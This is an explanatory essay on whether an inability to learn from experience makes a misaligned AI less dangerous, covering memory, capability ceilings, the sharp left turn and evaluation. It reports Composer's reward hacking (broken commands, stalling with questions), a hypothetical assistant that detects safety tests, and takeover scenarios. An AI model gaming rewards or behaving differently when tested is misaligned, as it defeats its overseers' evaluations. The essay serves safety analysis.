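# Whether limited ability to learn from experience makes a misaligned advanced AI less dangerous

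## What it means for an AI system not to learn from experience

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of writing and use them to produce text and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Companies train and release these models, then usually leave their internal workings unchanged. So a model that makes a mistake with one user on Monday is, other things being equal, just as likely to make it with another user on Friday. People keep learning from their mistakes throughout their lives, and researchers call the corresponding ability in machines continual learning.

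Researchers usually treat an AI system's inability to learn from experience as a shortcoming, because an assistant that never gets better at its job is less useful than one that does. This inability may also matter for safety. A future AI system might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If it were also very capable, it could do great harm, but it might be less dangerous if it could not learn from its own failures. Whether this is true depends largely on what "unable to learn" means, because a model whose inner workings never change can still adapt to a conversation, keep notes, and supply material for training its successor.

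### How developers train and release a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers set them. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of examples. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make a better output more likely. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by training it further on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones.

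Imperfect scoring can lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways that the task's designers did not intend. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions because the scoring penalises complexity. Reward hacking is distinct from misalignment, which concerns a system's goals rather than its behaviour on a task, and either can occur without the other.

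After training, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, and release it for people to use. Ordinary use runs inputs through the model's weights without changing them. A company can run many copies at once, and each running copy, with its own session and task, is called an instance. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, explains that on the standard picture, where nothing carries over from one interaction to the next, every instance has the same probability distribution of outputs for a given input, regardless of the user or date. In the paper's notation, a system draws its output for an input *x* from a distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is its internal state. For a frozen system, *z* keeps the value it had at release.

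*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. If a model does not suit its surroundings, human experts have to build a new one from new data, in effect doing the learning for it. This fairly describes the weights in most products, but it is too strong for the complete systems people use, which have other ways of retaining experience.

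### Where experience can leave a trace

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which proposes a test of learning in AI agents, distinguishes an agent's weights, θ, from its supporting state, *s*, which includes context and memory. Either may change between tasks. In a fixed-weight model, the weights stay the same during use (θₙ₊₁ = θₙ), but the supporting state may still change from *s*ₙ to *s*ₙ₊₁.

Experience leaves its most immediate trace in the context window, the text that a model takes as input, which can include instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and the results of commands. A model that reads a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task can often do the next one correctly. *Panini* (2026), a paper on memory for language models, points out that this in-context learning involves no explicit change to the weights. When the session ends, the model loses the context and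 whatever it had worked out, unless something saves it.

An AI system can save information in external memory, which means notes, files or databases outside the weights that the model can write to and read later. The arrangement can be very simple. Anthropic's documentation describes how it works in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands as well as answer questions. Each session begins with a fresh context. The software then loads instructions written by the user and notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions after the user corrected it. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's index of notes, whichever comes first. Longer notes are kept in separate files, which the model opens when it needs them. All of this is plain text that the user can read, edit or delete. *Panini* treats the ability to check, correct or remove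 a single record as essential to reliable continual learning.

Experience can also alter the software around the model, called scaffolding, which governs when the model runs, what goes into its context and which tools it can use. An agent that has struggled with a task might write a small program to do it and keep that program as a tool for later sessions. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, cites a coding agent that edited its own program in response to test results. Its score on a standard benchmark of software problems rose from 17% to 53%.

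Changing the weights during use is harder. Neural networks that train on something new tend to get worse at what they could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, although *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that large pre-trained networks suffer from it much less than small ones. Records of everyday use are also hard to train on, because it is often unclear what the model should have done instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's trained refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and nothing protects it from later updates.

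Finally, a company can record what a released model does and train the next version on the records. Cursor, which makes programming tools, does this unusually quickly with its model Composer. According to Jackson and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from people's interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. It uses these to compute new weights, tests the new version on its benchmarks, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison between versions, the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

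The same cycle produced reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding records in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's engineers corrected the scoring in both cases.

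Composer is a borderline case. Each version may have fixed weights for the few hours it is in service, but successive versions improve through use. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases and one-off retraining from continual learning because these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. However, a new release every five hours, built from the previous one's experience, comes close to such adaptation.

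### What counts as continual learning

Subramani and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, which is more or less a yes-or-no matter. They call it an *effective* continual learner to the extent that it undergoes these updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities from them efficiently, and does not catastrophically forget the abilities it already had. Persistence and forgetting are separate conditions. An update fails to persist if the system reverts to an earlier state, as when a new session opens with an empty context. Forgetting occurs when new learning overwrites an old skill.

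Effectiveness in this sense is a matter of degree. The notes files of today's coding agents are an early and limited form of continual learning. A single session long enough to hold several months of work would count for most practical purposes, even if the company erased it afterwards. Weight changes that last indefinitely would be a stronger form. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard for claiming that a system has learned. The improvement must persist over time and despite interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to situations beyond the remembered ones. Storing a record or improving a single result is not enough. A product with an excellent memory in the everyday sense could fail to meet any of these conditions.

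Informed people can disagree about whether the same chatbot learns because they define learning differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning, depending on whether the system adapts through its context, an external store or its parameters. Most chatbots already meet the lowest level. Dupoux and colleagues require a machine to direct its own learning while it acts in the world, and they find almost none that does. The most useful definition for questions of safety lies between these two. It counts lasting changes to an AI system, made during use, that improve later performance without erasing earlier skills. This excludes in-context learning that vanishes with the session but includes a notes file that helps in later sessions.

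Systems that learn equally well may differ in how much trouble they could cause. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third essay in the series by Subramani and colleagues, distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can carry a system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested before release. Updates are legible when a person can read what the system has learned, as with a text file, and inscrutable when nobody can, as with most changes to weights. Updates may also stay with one instance or reach many at once; an early example of sharing is several Claude Code agents working from one instructions file. These distinctions are all matters of degree. For example, saved neural activations may be harder to read than prose but easier than a change in the weights. The essay rates the dangers of continual learning as much more severe when updates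 are both unbounded and inscrutable.

The five kinds of trace tend to fall in different places on these scales:

| Where the trace sits | How far it can take the system from the tested version | Whether a person can read it | Which instances it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | As far as one session allows | Yes | One |
| External memory | As far as the model can load and use what it stores | Yes, if it is text | One user's or project's, or many that share a store |
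| Scaffolding and tools | Further, since new code can add new abilities | Yes, with effort | All that run the same software |
| Weights | No built-in limit | Rarely | One customer's copy, or every copy |
| Next model | No built-in limit, though the developer can test each version first | Rarely | All instances of the new version |

### One mistake and what follows it

Suppose a company's automated tests work only if Redis, a database program, is running on the same machine. A coding agent wrongly believes that the tests run on their own. When a user asks for a small repair, the agent makes the right change, runs the tests, sees them fail, and concludes that the change was wrong. It then spends an hour rewriting correct code, until the user explains that the tests need Redis. Suppose the agent makes this mistake in nine out of ten attempts. A week later, the user opens a new session and asks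 for a similar repair.

If the agent has no memory, the odds are still nine in ten, because the weights are the same and the explanation disappeared with the old session, even if the agent used it well at the time. The agent might read the error message more carefully this time and work out the cause itself, but that would be in-context learning, and it would have to work out the cause again the following week.

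A notes file lets the agent carry a lesson into later sessions without any change to its weights. If it writes down after the first failure that the tests need Redis, the software loads that line into the new session, and the agent starts the database before doing anything else. If someone deletes the line, the error returns at its old rate. If the agent had misread the failure and written that the tests were unreliable, it might ignore genuine failures in every later session. Even a correct note may not work. Anthropic cautions that Claude treats its notes as context, not as enforced rules, and anything in the index beyond the size limit does not load at the start of a session. However, a user who opens the file can fix a bad note in seconds, and can remove a good one once the company stops using Redis.

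With a weight update, a training process uses the record of the failed session to shift the weights towards checking for the database first, so the agent needs no note. The agent may also learn something more general, such as looking for missing programs before blaming the code, and apply it in projects that don't use Redis. But the lesson could spread too far, so that the agent starts databases no one wants, or the update could make the agent worse at some unrelated skill. A single episode may well change little, since Jackson and colleagues need large batches of interactions to see any progress. If the update does go wrong, the user can't remove it by deleting a line, as they could with a note.

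### The question

A misaligned agent could hold false beliefs too. It might think nobody reads the logs of its actions, try something forbidden, and fail because somebody does. How it acts the next time is one part of a wider comparison.

Suppose two AI systems have the same harmful goals and the same ability on the day of their release. The fixed system can adapt within a session, but it starts each new session with its original weights and supporting state, (θ₀, *s*₀). The learning system also starts at (θ₀, *s*₀), but experience then changes its weights, its supporting state or both. The question is whether the fixed system is less dangerous, where danger combines the probability of harm with its severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk in the same way.

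It is important to compare systems with equal starting ability, because a model can be highly capable at release from training alone, and weakness at release protects against danger differently from an inability to learn afterwards. Real systems also fall between the extremes. A model with fixed weights and a notes file cannot learn by updating its weights, but it can save what it finds, and many instances may share their findings. An argument that holds for a system with no lasting memory may therefore fail for one with fixed weights and good notes.

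An inability to learn from experience could affect how dangerous a system is in four ways, and it might reduce the danger in one while making no difference in another. The most obvious is how capable the system becomes. If a system that learns and one that doesn't start out equally capable, the first may or may not pull far ahead of what the second can do by reasoning within a session. Another is how well testing describes the system in use. Developers test a model before release, and their results apply to what people later use only to the extent that the system has stayed the same or changed in ways the tests anticipated.

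A system whose harmful plan fails might try again with a better plan, repeat the error, or get no second chance because its overseers have shut it down. How much the ability to learn adds to the danger depends on which of these outcomes is likely and on whether the plan needed practice.

The last difference is whether the system's goals stay the same. Both systems start with the same harmful goals, but a system that changes during use can drift, meaning that its behaviour or goals change gradually because of what it encounters. Drift might make a harmful goal worse or gradually remove it. It might also give harmful goals to a system that started without any, though that case is outside this comparison.

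## Whether a system that cannot learn has a ceiling on its capability

If two systems start with equal ability and only one of them can learn, the learner should eventually become more capable. This makes the fixed system less dangerous only if its ceiling is below the level at which a hostile system could do grave harm. A system that could never do better than a large team of excellent scientists, for example, would still be very dangerous if it were hostile.

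The most developed argument for a ceiling comes from *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) by Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on AI designs that resemble the human brain. The argument is part of a broader, more pessimistic case about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any person.

### The sealed box

Open-ended learning means building new knowledge on new knowledge, without limit and without outside help. Byrnes asks whether language models could do this if millions of them were sealed in a box with a virtual world to act in for the equivalent of thousands of years. When the box was opened, would it contain new sciences and technologies, each built on earlier ones that the models had also worked out for themselves? Humans have already passed a similar test. People today have much the same brains as people who lived 30,000 years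 ago, yet over that time humans invented writing, mathematics and industry without outside teaching.

Byrnes thinks that today's language models would fail the test however long the box stayed shut. Byrnes credits them with deep and wide understanding while they run, but sees a problem with where they could store anything new. If their weights stayed fixed and they wrote down whatever they discovered, after a few centuries their notes would amount to a library of textbooks, which they would have to load into their context windows to use. Byrnes doubts that they could use it, because language models cope badly with a mass of interconnected ideas that resembles nothing in their training data.

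Byrnes has illustrated the difficulty with linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices. If a developer removed every trace of the subject from a model's training data and then put the best textbooks in its context, Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A model with *L* layers can take at most *L* sequential steps of reasoning before choosing its next token. It has to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors, and a subject may contain longer chains of new ideas than one pass through the layers allows. On this view, taking notes does not help, because the model must make sense of them from scratch each time with the same weights. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over weeks of study, so that a page that made no sense in the first week becomes easy to read.

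Nobody has run this experiment, and there is a reasonable case that the model would do better than Byrnes predicts. A model's output becomes part of its input, so over *T* tokens it can take up to *L* × *T* steps in sequence. Once it has written down an idea that took many steps to reach, even its lowest layers can use those words at the next step. Critics add that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes replies that a good textbook already contains such explanations, and that the model's notes only add more of the same. Reasoning alone can't settle how much a model with fixed weights can newly understand from well-chosen text, although at least one of these critics concedes that current models are bad at it.

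If notes are not enough, the new knowledge has to go into the weights, and the models need some way to select which of their ideas to learn. Byrnes argues that if they trained on whatever seemed right to them, their errors would compound until the whole effort failed. Selection would have to depend on something more reliable, such as whether a plan achieved its aim. Byrnes calls this consequentialism, meaning that the system has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that will satisfy them. Over the centuries, such updates would make up more and more of what the models had learned, and the influence of their original training on human writing would shrink towards zero.

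### Why Byrnes does not find this reassuring

Byrnes's larger argument starts from the observation that random actions would almost never build a company or produce a new scientific theory, so a successful AI must have some way of choosing its actions. Byrnes sees only two ways that work in practice, which are imitating people and searching for whatever achieves the system's goals. He thinks language models owe nearly all their ability to imitation, and that they are not ruthless by default because the people they imitate are not. A system that searches has no such restraint. With enough optimisation, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught lying. Evolution gave humans social instincts that hold them back, but nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into AI.

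Byrnes therefore sees two possibilities. Language models may always rely on imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and some other kind of AI eventually will. Or developers may find a way to give language models open-ended learning, which will make them ruthless. Byrnes expects the former but thinks it hardly matters which happens, because AI that could invent whole new industries by itself would be worth so much that developers will keep trying until they build it. Byrnes expects that AI to kill everyone unless alignment theory advances first.

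The supposed ceiling applies to one kind of system and protects people only until somebody builds another kind, so Byrnes does not conclude that we are safe. If two systems have the same harmful goals from the start, the claim about capability matters more than the claim about ruthlessness. If Byrnes is right, only the fixed system would eventually exhaust what it could do with human knowledge.

A reader of the essay objected that intelligent adults who could read and write but couldn't remember anything for longer than an hour might still manage to invent more or less anything, if they took obsessive notes and steadily improved how they took them. If so, a model with fixed weights and a good notes file need not have a ceiling on its capability. Byrnes answers that language models lack the general skill of making sense of an unfamiliar subject, which these adults would have. He argues that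 a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but not how the person gets from one to the other. Training on the diaries of a thousand people learning category theory would teach it the theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not that general skill. This reply depends on what imitation alone can teach, and developers now also train their models in other ways.

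Another objection is that consequentialist updates need not crowd out everything else. A developer could keep training the model's character for as long as the model kept learning. People also often interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which strengthens those values, and a model might do the same. These are fair reasons to doubt that open-ended learning must end in ruthlessness. They are less reassuring if a system's values are harmful to begin with, because interpreting experience this way would help the system preserve those values as it became more capable.

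### The sharp left turn

A related dispute concerns what human evolution suggests about how suddenly an AI might gain ability. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, predicted that some team's AI would begin to generalise far beyond its training. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would probably not need specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having been selected for rocket engineering. Soares expected its good behaviour to break down at the same time. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but once people could reason in general terms they invented condoms. Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for this combination, in which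 capability carries over to new situations but alignment does not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, had given a reason to expect that combination. When a system has a false belief, its predictions fail, and the failures push it towards the truth. Harmful goals aren't corrected this way, because a system can pursue one and still predict accurately. On this account, experience would tend to make a misaligned system more competent without making it behave any better.

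Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that humanity's leap has a simpler explanation. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, so what they learn is lost and each generation starts again from almost nothing. Progress accelerated once our ancestors could hand down substantial amounts of knowledge. AI developers have no comparable loss to end, since they already train their models on what humanity has written down. Pope concluded that human evolution gives no grounds for expecting a sudden leap in AI.

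Both the biology and the conclusion are open to dispute. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, points out that animals had many ways of passing on what they learned or built. For example, young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which is a lot of neurons for learning by imitation. If animals could already pass on so much, being able to pass on more may not explain what happened to humans. The reply suggests that the decisive change may have been culture itself, a second process of evolution that ran on human brains much faster than genetic evolution. Culture may even have depended on a small discovery, which would make a sudden jump more likely. Nobody knows enough about what happened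 to humans to rule out such a jump for AI.

Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), makes a different criticism of Pope. Scientific progress requires people to generate ideas, pass them on, select the good ones and build on them, but Pope's account covers only the first two. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will emerge knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. According to Byrnes, the AI models available in early 2025 could not do this to any significant degree, and they could accumulate ideas only within a context window or when a developer trained them. An AI that generates ideas without selecting or accumulating them is still useful, because people can do the rest, but it will not go far beyond human knowledge by itself.

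Byrnes allowed for one important exception, formal mathematics. A proof assistant, such as the program Lean, checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so an AI can search for proofs, keep the ones that pass, and in theory improve without limit. Nothing comparable exists for military strategy or running a business, where people rely on their own sense of whether an idea is coherent. That sense also improves with practice, even when no one supplies the right answers.

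If Pope is right, a fixed system loses little by being unable to learn, because training has already given it humanity's accumulated knowledge. If Byrnes is right, training gives it that knowledge but not the ability to add to it. A learning system with the same goals would then have a large advantage in the long run. It would also be more likely to take a sharp left turn, because its own discoveries would keep opening up options that nobody had trained it to handle.

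### More capable models that still do not learn in use

Even if a released model has a ceiling, its developer can release a better one. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, although human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. In August OpenAI's Astra, also unreleased, solved ten major open problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI admitted that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). By the end of September it had solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow (Williams,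 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). No customers were using these models, so learning on the job from customers cannot explain the improvement.

A sequence like this weakens any general claim that systems which do not learn in use cannot become very dangerous. It does not weaken the claim that a system that learns in use is more dangerous than an otherwise similar one that does not, because both would start from the higher level and only the first could keep improving by itself. But that further improvement matters less if the starting level is already high enough for catastrophe. Some of Byrnes's critics make a similar point about AI research. They argue that current models already know the relevant statistics, computer science and engineering, and that the field still has many improvements that need no new concepts. A fixed system might therefore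 automate AI research without learning new concepts itself, and the systems it built might not share its limits.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the future of AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks that talk of continual learning confuses two different abilities. One is adaptation through very long contexts, which would let an AI instance get used to a particular job without acquiring deep new skills. The other is frequent updates to all the model's weights that give it insights as deep as those it gets from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without wrecking its other abilities. Nesov thinks this stronger kind would probably be enough for AI to redesign its own architecture and improve itself rapidly. He thinks the weaker kind would be valuable to businesses and put many people out of work, but would not by itself make human extinction much more likely in the next few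 years. Others doubt this, because even the weaker kind might let AI carry out much longer tasks. Nesov also accepts that the weaker kind could develop into the stronger one by small steps.

Nesov does not consider AI safe even if it lacks both abilities. Such models might still run an industrial expansion that built more than 400 terawatts of data centres by 2050, roughly a hundred times the electricity the world uses today. Nesov thinks they would be in an excellent position to take over well before then, perhaps peacefully and gradually. Nesov does see one advantage in the limit, since people might manage to keep models without continual learning fairly well aligned even during such an expansion. That would not help with a system that is misaligned from the start. No experiment yet supports Nesov's judgements, but they show how someone can believe that learning makes an enormous difference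 to capability and still think a fixed system's ceiling is above the level needed for takeover.

### Proofs that went beyond published work

When Byrnes wrote the 2025 review, AI had not proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. The results of autumn 2026 are a much harder test of the claim that language models cannot get far beyond what people have written.

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems of finding the best arrangement among a vast number of possibilities, such as dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. As far as anyone knows, computers can't efficiently find the best answer to many of these problems, but they can get within a guaranteed distance of it. The conjecture implies that for a wide range of problems, doing even slightly better than the standard method is as hard as finding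 the exact answer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture along with several hundred other results.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). But its central device was a completely new code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few random checks expose errors. It was neither of the codes specialists would have expected, and Moshkovitz called it "alien craziness". The same release included a way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^(9/4) steps, using an approach quite different from the one behind the previous record of about *n*^2.37.

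The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis, according to Torres (*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Written out in ordinary mathematical language, the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

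From what they have disclosed, the two companies appear to have used finished models in the ordinary way. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the October results to an internal frontier model, and Dent, in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), reports the company's statement that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Ordinary prompting doesn't change a model's weights, though the statement doesn't strictly rule out a change. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work under an expert's guidance. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and then watching Claude race ahead near the end. His account leaves open whether Anthropic updated or replaced the model during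 those months.

These results count most heavily against the premise that language models cannot go far beyond existing human work. A new code that surprises a specialist is a new idea by any ordinary standard. Byrnes could reply that the models did not get this ability from imitation. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers observed before the October release that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so a model that learns from them rarely sees how anyone found the answer. If models search well anyway, they probably learned to do so from something other than published proofs, and the obvious candidate is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In that case Byrnes was wrong to credit nearly all of their ability to imitation, but language models may already have started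 down the second branch of the either-or.

The premise that new ideas need a selection mechanism holds up better. Lean can reject a bad proof with near-certainty, and for the Riemann hypothesis a gifted mathematician also judged which approaches deserved more work. Mathematics was the field in which Byrnes expected AI to be able to improve without human judgement. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including improvements to AI itself. Williams, by contrast, raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

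The Riemann proof also bears on whether fixed weights can handle a large body of new and interconnected material. Byrnes would expect them to fail on an argument like this one, which runs to 250,000 pages. If Anthropic did not retrain Claude during the work, Claude must have relied on saved text and Lean's checks to keep the argument consistent. But according to a specialist whose view Torres reports, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Claude was presumably trained on that theory, so the subject was not new to it.

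There are even signs that AI discoveries are building on one another. In August Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to prove the hypothesis, had failed but had found a new result about the function's zeros, which extended the ideas of human mathematicians. Alpöge's timeline of the eventual proof begins with one of the results that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends on November 16. OpenAI also built on its own October result on matrices, proving in November that no method can improve on that result's exponent of 9/4 (Aaronson, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). So AI systems can build on earlier AI discoveries without any one of them learning continuously, because later sessions can use the published papers. People still chose the problems and decided what to publish, which a group of misaligned instances with a shared store of notes would have to do for themselves.

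### Where checking is slow

AI research would make a useful test because researchers can measure whether a new training method works, but only slowly. They could ask a model to invent a method as good as one that people recently devised, giving it a budget for experiments but not showing it the human method. If Yudkowsky's claim holds for everything testable, a model that can prove famous conjectures should do well.

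There is reason to doubt it. An experiment of this kind is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, and its results are noisier, so the model would have far fewer chances within a session to learn which of its hunches were good. It would have to rely more on its own judgement, and Byrnes's argument about selection predicts trouble there. If the model clearly failed, that would suggest that the proofs depended on quick and certain checks. Clear success would be evidence against Byrnes's argument.

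The researchers would need a model whose training ended before the human method became public, since a later one might remember the answer. But whether a model invents a method or remembers it may matter little for safety, because a developer can make up for a model's lack of inventiveness by adding recent discoveries to the next model's training data.

Such a test would still fall well short of the sealed box, as the proofs do, because people set a well-defined problem and the work does not go on for centuries. In the box, models would have to choose their own problems for all that time, in fields with no equivalent of Lean, and discard their mistakes before too much later work depended on them. Researchers could try a modest version of the box by removing a subject from a model's training data, as in the linear algebra example, fixing its weights, and giving many instances a shared library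 and no human help. If later discoveries kept building on earlier ones, the case for a ceiling would be much weaker. If the library filled up with errors, or the instances stopped making progress, that would be the first direct evidence for Byrnes's argument.

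## Whether a fixed system is easier to test and correct

A system capable of grave harm may still be safe to release if its developer knows how it will behave, and fixed weights should make that easier to find out. With fixed weights, evaluators test the same model that people will later use, so their findings hold until the next version comes out. If the system keeps learning, their findings apply only to the version they tested.

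In a February 2026 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, how stable the alignment of millions of interacting agents could be. Amodei answered that a huge number of things can go wrong because the agents meet a huge number of situations, but that they are all in effect the same person and "the alignment is a constant thing". He said this had made alignment easier so far, and that agents able to learn on the job would bring new problems.

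Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each session, and an evaluator runs *n* independent sessions without seeing any misbehavior. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* is more than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean sessions, the evaluator can be fairly confident that *p* is below one in a thousand. There could still be close to a thousand incidents a day if people use the model a million times a day. The estimate remains valid for as long as *p* stays the same, but in a system that learns, *p* may change after testing. The calculation also assumes that the test sessions resemble real ones, and it fails if the model can tell them apart.

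### How test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it before release. Suppose its weights then change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, even if nobody has attacked it, CodeBot may know much more about breaking into software, because security researchers have legitimately discussed the subject with it. It may also refuse less often. Most people who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, so a system that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in. CodeBot may even have learned to recognise the formal wording and systematic questions of a safety test, and to be more careful when it meets them.

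Regularly retesting a system that keeps learning is hard, as the researcher Stephanie Chan explains in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk that she updated in 2026. With each major release, developers publish a model card that reports the results of extensive tests. Those tests cost too much to run continually, and so does the reinforcement learning that developers use to align a model. Chan gives the example of every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Repeating the same tests could also teach the models to pass them, especially if the results feed back into what the models learn.

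Chan thinks some methods might still work on a system that keeps learning. One is to run classifiers that flag harmful content while the system is in use. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks that a system's behaviour stays the same under changes to the input that shouldn't matter. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, and an evaluator can check this in 2030 even if the laws have changed since 2025. But Chan knows of no one who has applied these methods to continual learning, and she doubts that they would be enough.

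A model with fixed weights is still hard to test fully if it also has a large external memory. Automated tools can put a model through thousands of test scenarios before release. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, evaluators could also invent a memory store as large as the one an agent would build up over months of work, but they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one. The argument that a fixed system is easier to test therefore applies in full only to a system that starts every session with its original weights and memory. A system that keeps notes comes close if its operator can erase them, because erasing them restores the version that the evaluators tested.

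### Testing where a system might go

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how a learning system changes, not just how it starts. They describe the system's behaviour after each turn of each session by a profile of what it can do and what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses a harmful request. Every copy starts with the same profile, but different experiences then change the copies in different ways. Evaluators need to know which profiles the system could reach, how likely it is to reach the bad ones, and which profile any given copy is moving towards.

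To find out, the authors would put many copies through long artificial histories before release. Evaluators would script some of these histories, simulated users would react to the system in others, and in the rest the system would choose its own next steps. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test each copy and plot its profile. They would then use the records to train a monitor that predicts a copy's future profile from its current state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor would warn of trouble early enough for someone to intervene.

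The paper acknowledges that two features of complicated systems could defeat this plan. The first is chaos, as in the weather, where tiny differences in starting conditions grow exponentially, so forecasts fail beyond a certain point even when the rules are known exactly. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, and which one it settles into may depend on where it starts. Every simulation might end in good behaviour even though some rare sequence of inputs would produce much worse behaviour. A single bad result would prove that such a danger exists, but good results could not rule it out, however many there were.

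Developers could reduce both problems by choosing ways of learning that are easier to predict. For example, they could limit how much experience a system accumulates before it is tested again, or pause learning and roll it back when the monitor can no longer track the system. It is unclear how well any of this would work, because existing tests of this kind cover only narrow tasks. Most of this work is unnecessary for a fixed system without memory, because its profile does not change. That advantage depends on evaluators having measured the starting profile correctly.

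### Three ways learning could change goals

A learning system's skills will obviously change, but it is less obvious why its goals would. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways its goals might change.

A system that keeps learning after release trains on tasks that nobody chose with safety in mind. Before release, a developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add others that reinforce good behaviour. Afterwards, customers set the tasks, and the system learns whatever helps it do well at them. Some jobs reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who work in sales often get better at manipulating others. An AI might pick up similar habits and carry them into unrelated work, since training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave much more widely.

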